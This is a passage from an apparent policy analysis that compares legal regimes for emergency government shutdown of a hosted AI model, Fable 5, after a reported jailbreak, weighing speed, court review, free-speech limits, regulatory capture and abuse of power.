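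| June 30 | A private letter ends the controls. Customers learn that Fable 5 will return, but not why officials changed their minds. | The Secretary must explain the end of the order to Anthropic and publish the explanation. | Commerce drops the case or asks the judge to lift any order. |

The 18 days fell within the 45 days of a provisional order, so the government would never have had to make a full written finding. The hearing decision wouldn't have been due until July 15. Only Anthropic's request to end the order had a deadline within the 18 days, because the Secretary has 14 days to answer it.

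Anthropic would still have learned much more on the first night than it did in June, including what it had to do to get the models back. Other developers would have waited two weeks for the first official explanation, or longer if the Secretary published it late. Anthropic could have released the order itself, because Section 8 doesn't require developers to keep orders secret.

The FRONTIER Act might also have weakened Anthropic's main defense over the jailbreak, which was that other public models found the same flaws. The bill excludes dangerous information that people can get elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic could still have argued that the flaws were already known, or that the model's help was publicly available and so fell outside the part of the definition about weapons.

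Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have had to prepare evidence for a judge on a Friday evening. According to Anthropic, they had given the company only a verbal account. Customers might have kept access to Fable 5 throughout, and other developers could have learned from a ruling. But if the jailbreak was dangerous, hackers could have found out about it from a public petition while the model was still online, so Commerce would have needed to file the details under seal.

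Rasser's agency would have had until June 15 to check the jailbreak and could then have ordered a patch instead of a shutdown. But its written determination wouldn't have been due until mid-July. If officials had ended the order on June 30, they might have argued that they no longer had to explain it. Congress could prevent this by requiring the determination even when an order ends early.

### Speed, capture and abuse

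Export controls have the advantage of already existing, and in June they took two models offline in under five hours. Mowshowitz argues that a dangerous model has to be taken down before the decision is debated, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* similarly argues that the government must keep the authority to act when private evaluators fail.

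The need for evidence is a serious problem for the court-first draft. Judges can issue emergency orders without hearing the other side, and Mowshowitz notes that workplace-safety law already works this way, but Commerce would still need evidence. If it had only a phone call and a hunch, perhaps it shouldn't be able to shut off a product that hospitals use. But the evidence of a real attack might be just as uncertain in the first few hours.

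The FRONTIER Act's orders take effect on delivery, so the need for speed isn't an argument against it. That need also doesn't justify 45 days without court review, because a court could review a provisional order within a week or two while the model stayed offline. Prompt review might also protect the law from a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher regard restrictions on access to a hosted model as a prior restraint, and *Freedman* allows only a brief restraint before a court reviews it.

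Others worry that open procedures favor the companies with the most lawyers. Unlike a small developer, OpenAI can comment on every proposed safety requirement. Evaluators may also go easy on the laboratories that pay them. Rasser replies that secrecy is worse, because the June order began with one chief executive's private conversation with a cabinet secretary. That is good evidence of unequal access, but it doesn't show that Amazon got the outcome it wanted, and its researchers may have found a real problem. Conflict-of-interest rules and public funding for evaluators would address the worry better than hiding the criteria, which the largest companies tend to learn anyway.

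Openness can also cause delay, as the slow hearings over uranium exports showed. The harm depends on what is delayed. A model stays offline while its developer challenges an emergency order, which hurts the developer and its customers, whereas a long comment period on a chip license makes an honest buyer wait. A safety regime could reasonably give developers a fast hearing after an emergency order without holding a public hearing on every chip sale.

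The fear of abuse is harder to answer. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may need to restrict a model temporarily, but says officials could secretly demand changes to what a model tells people as a condition of release. It wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to override a restriction. An analyst at the Cato Institute thought the unexplained June shutdown made it especially important to examine how AI bills affect free speech.

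Officials may not need to issue an order, because they could threaten one in a phone call and the developer might give in before anyone had to write down a reason. The FRONTIER Act might cover such a call, since it forbids any other official action meant to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But the developer would have to sue to enforce the Act, and Anthropic's gratitude toward the administration after June suggests that a lawsuit is unlikely.

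Someone who expects any such power to be abused could ask Congress to state that using a hosted model isn't an export, and to create no new emergency power. That would probably have kept Fable 5 online in June, but it would leave officials with few ways to act if the next jailbreak is as dangerous as Sacks said this one was.
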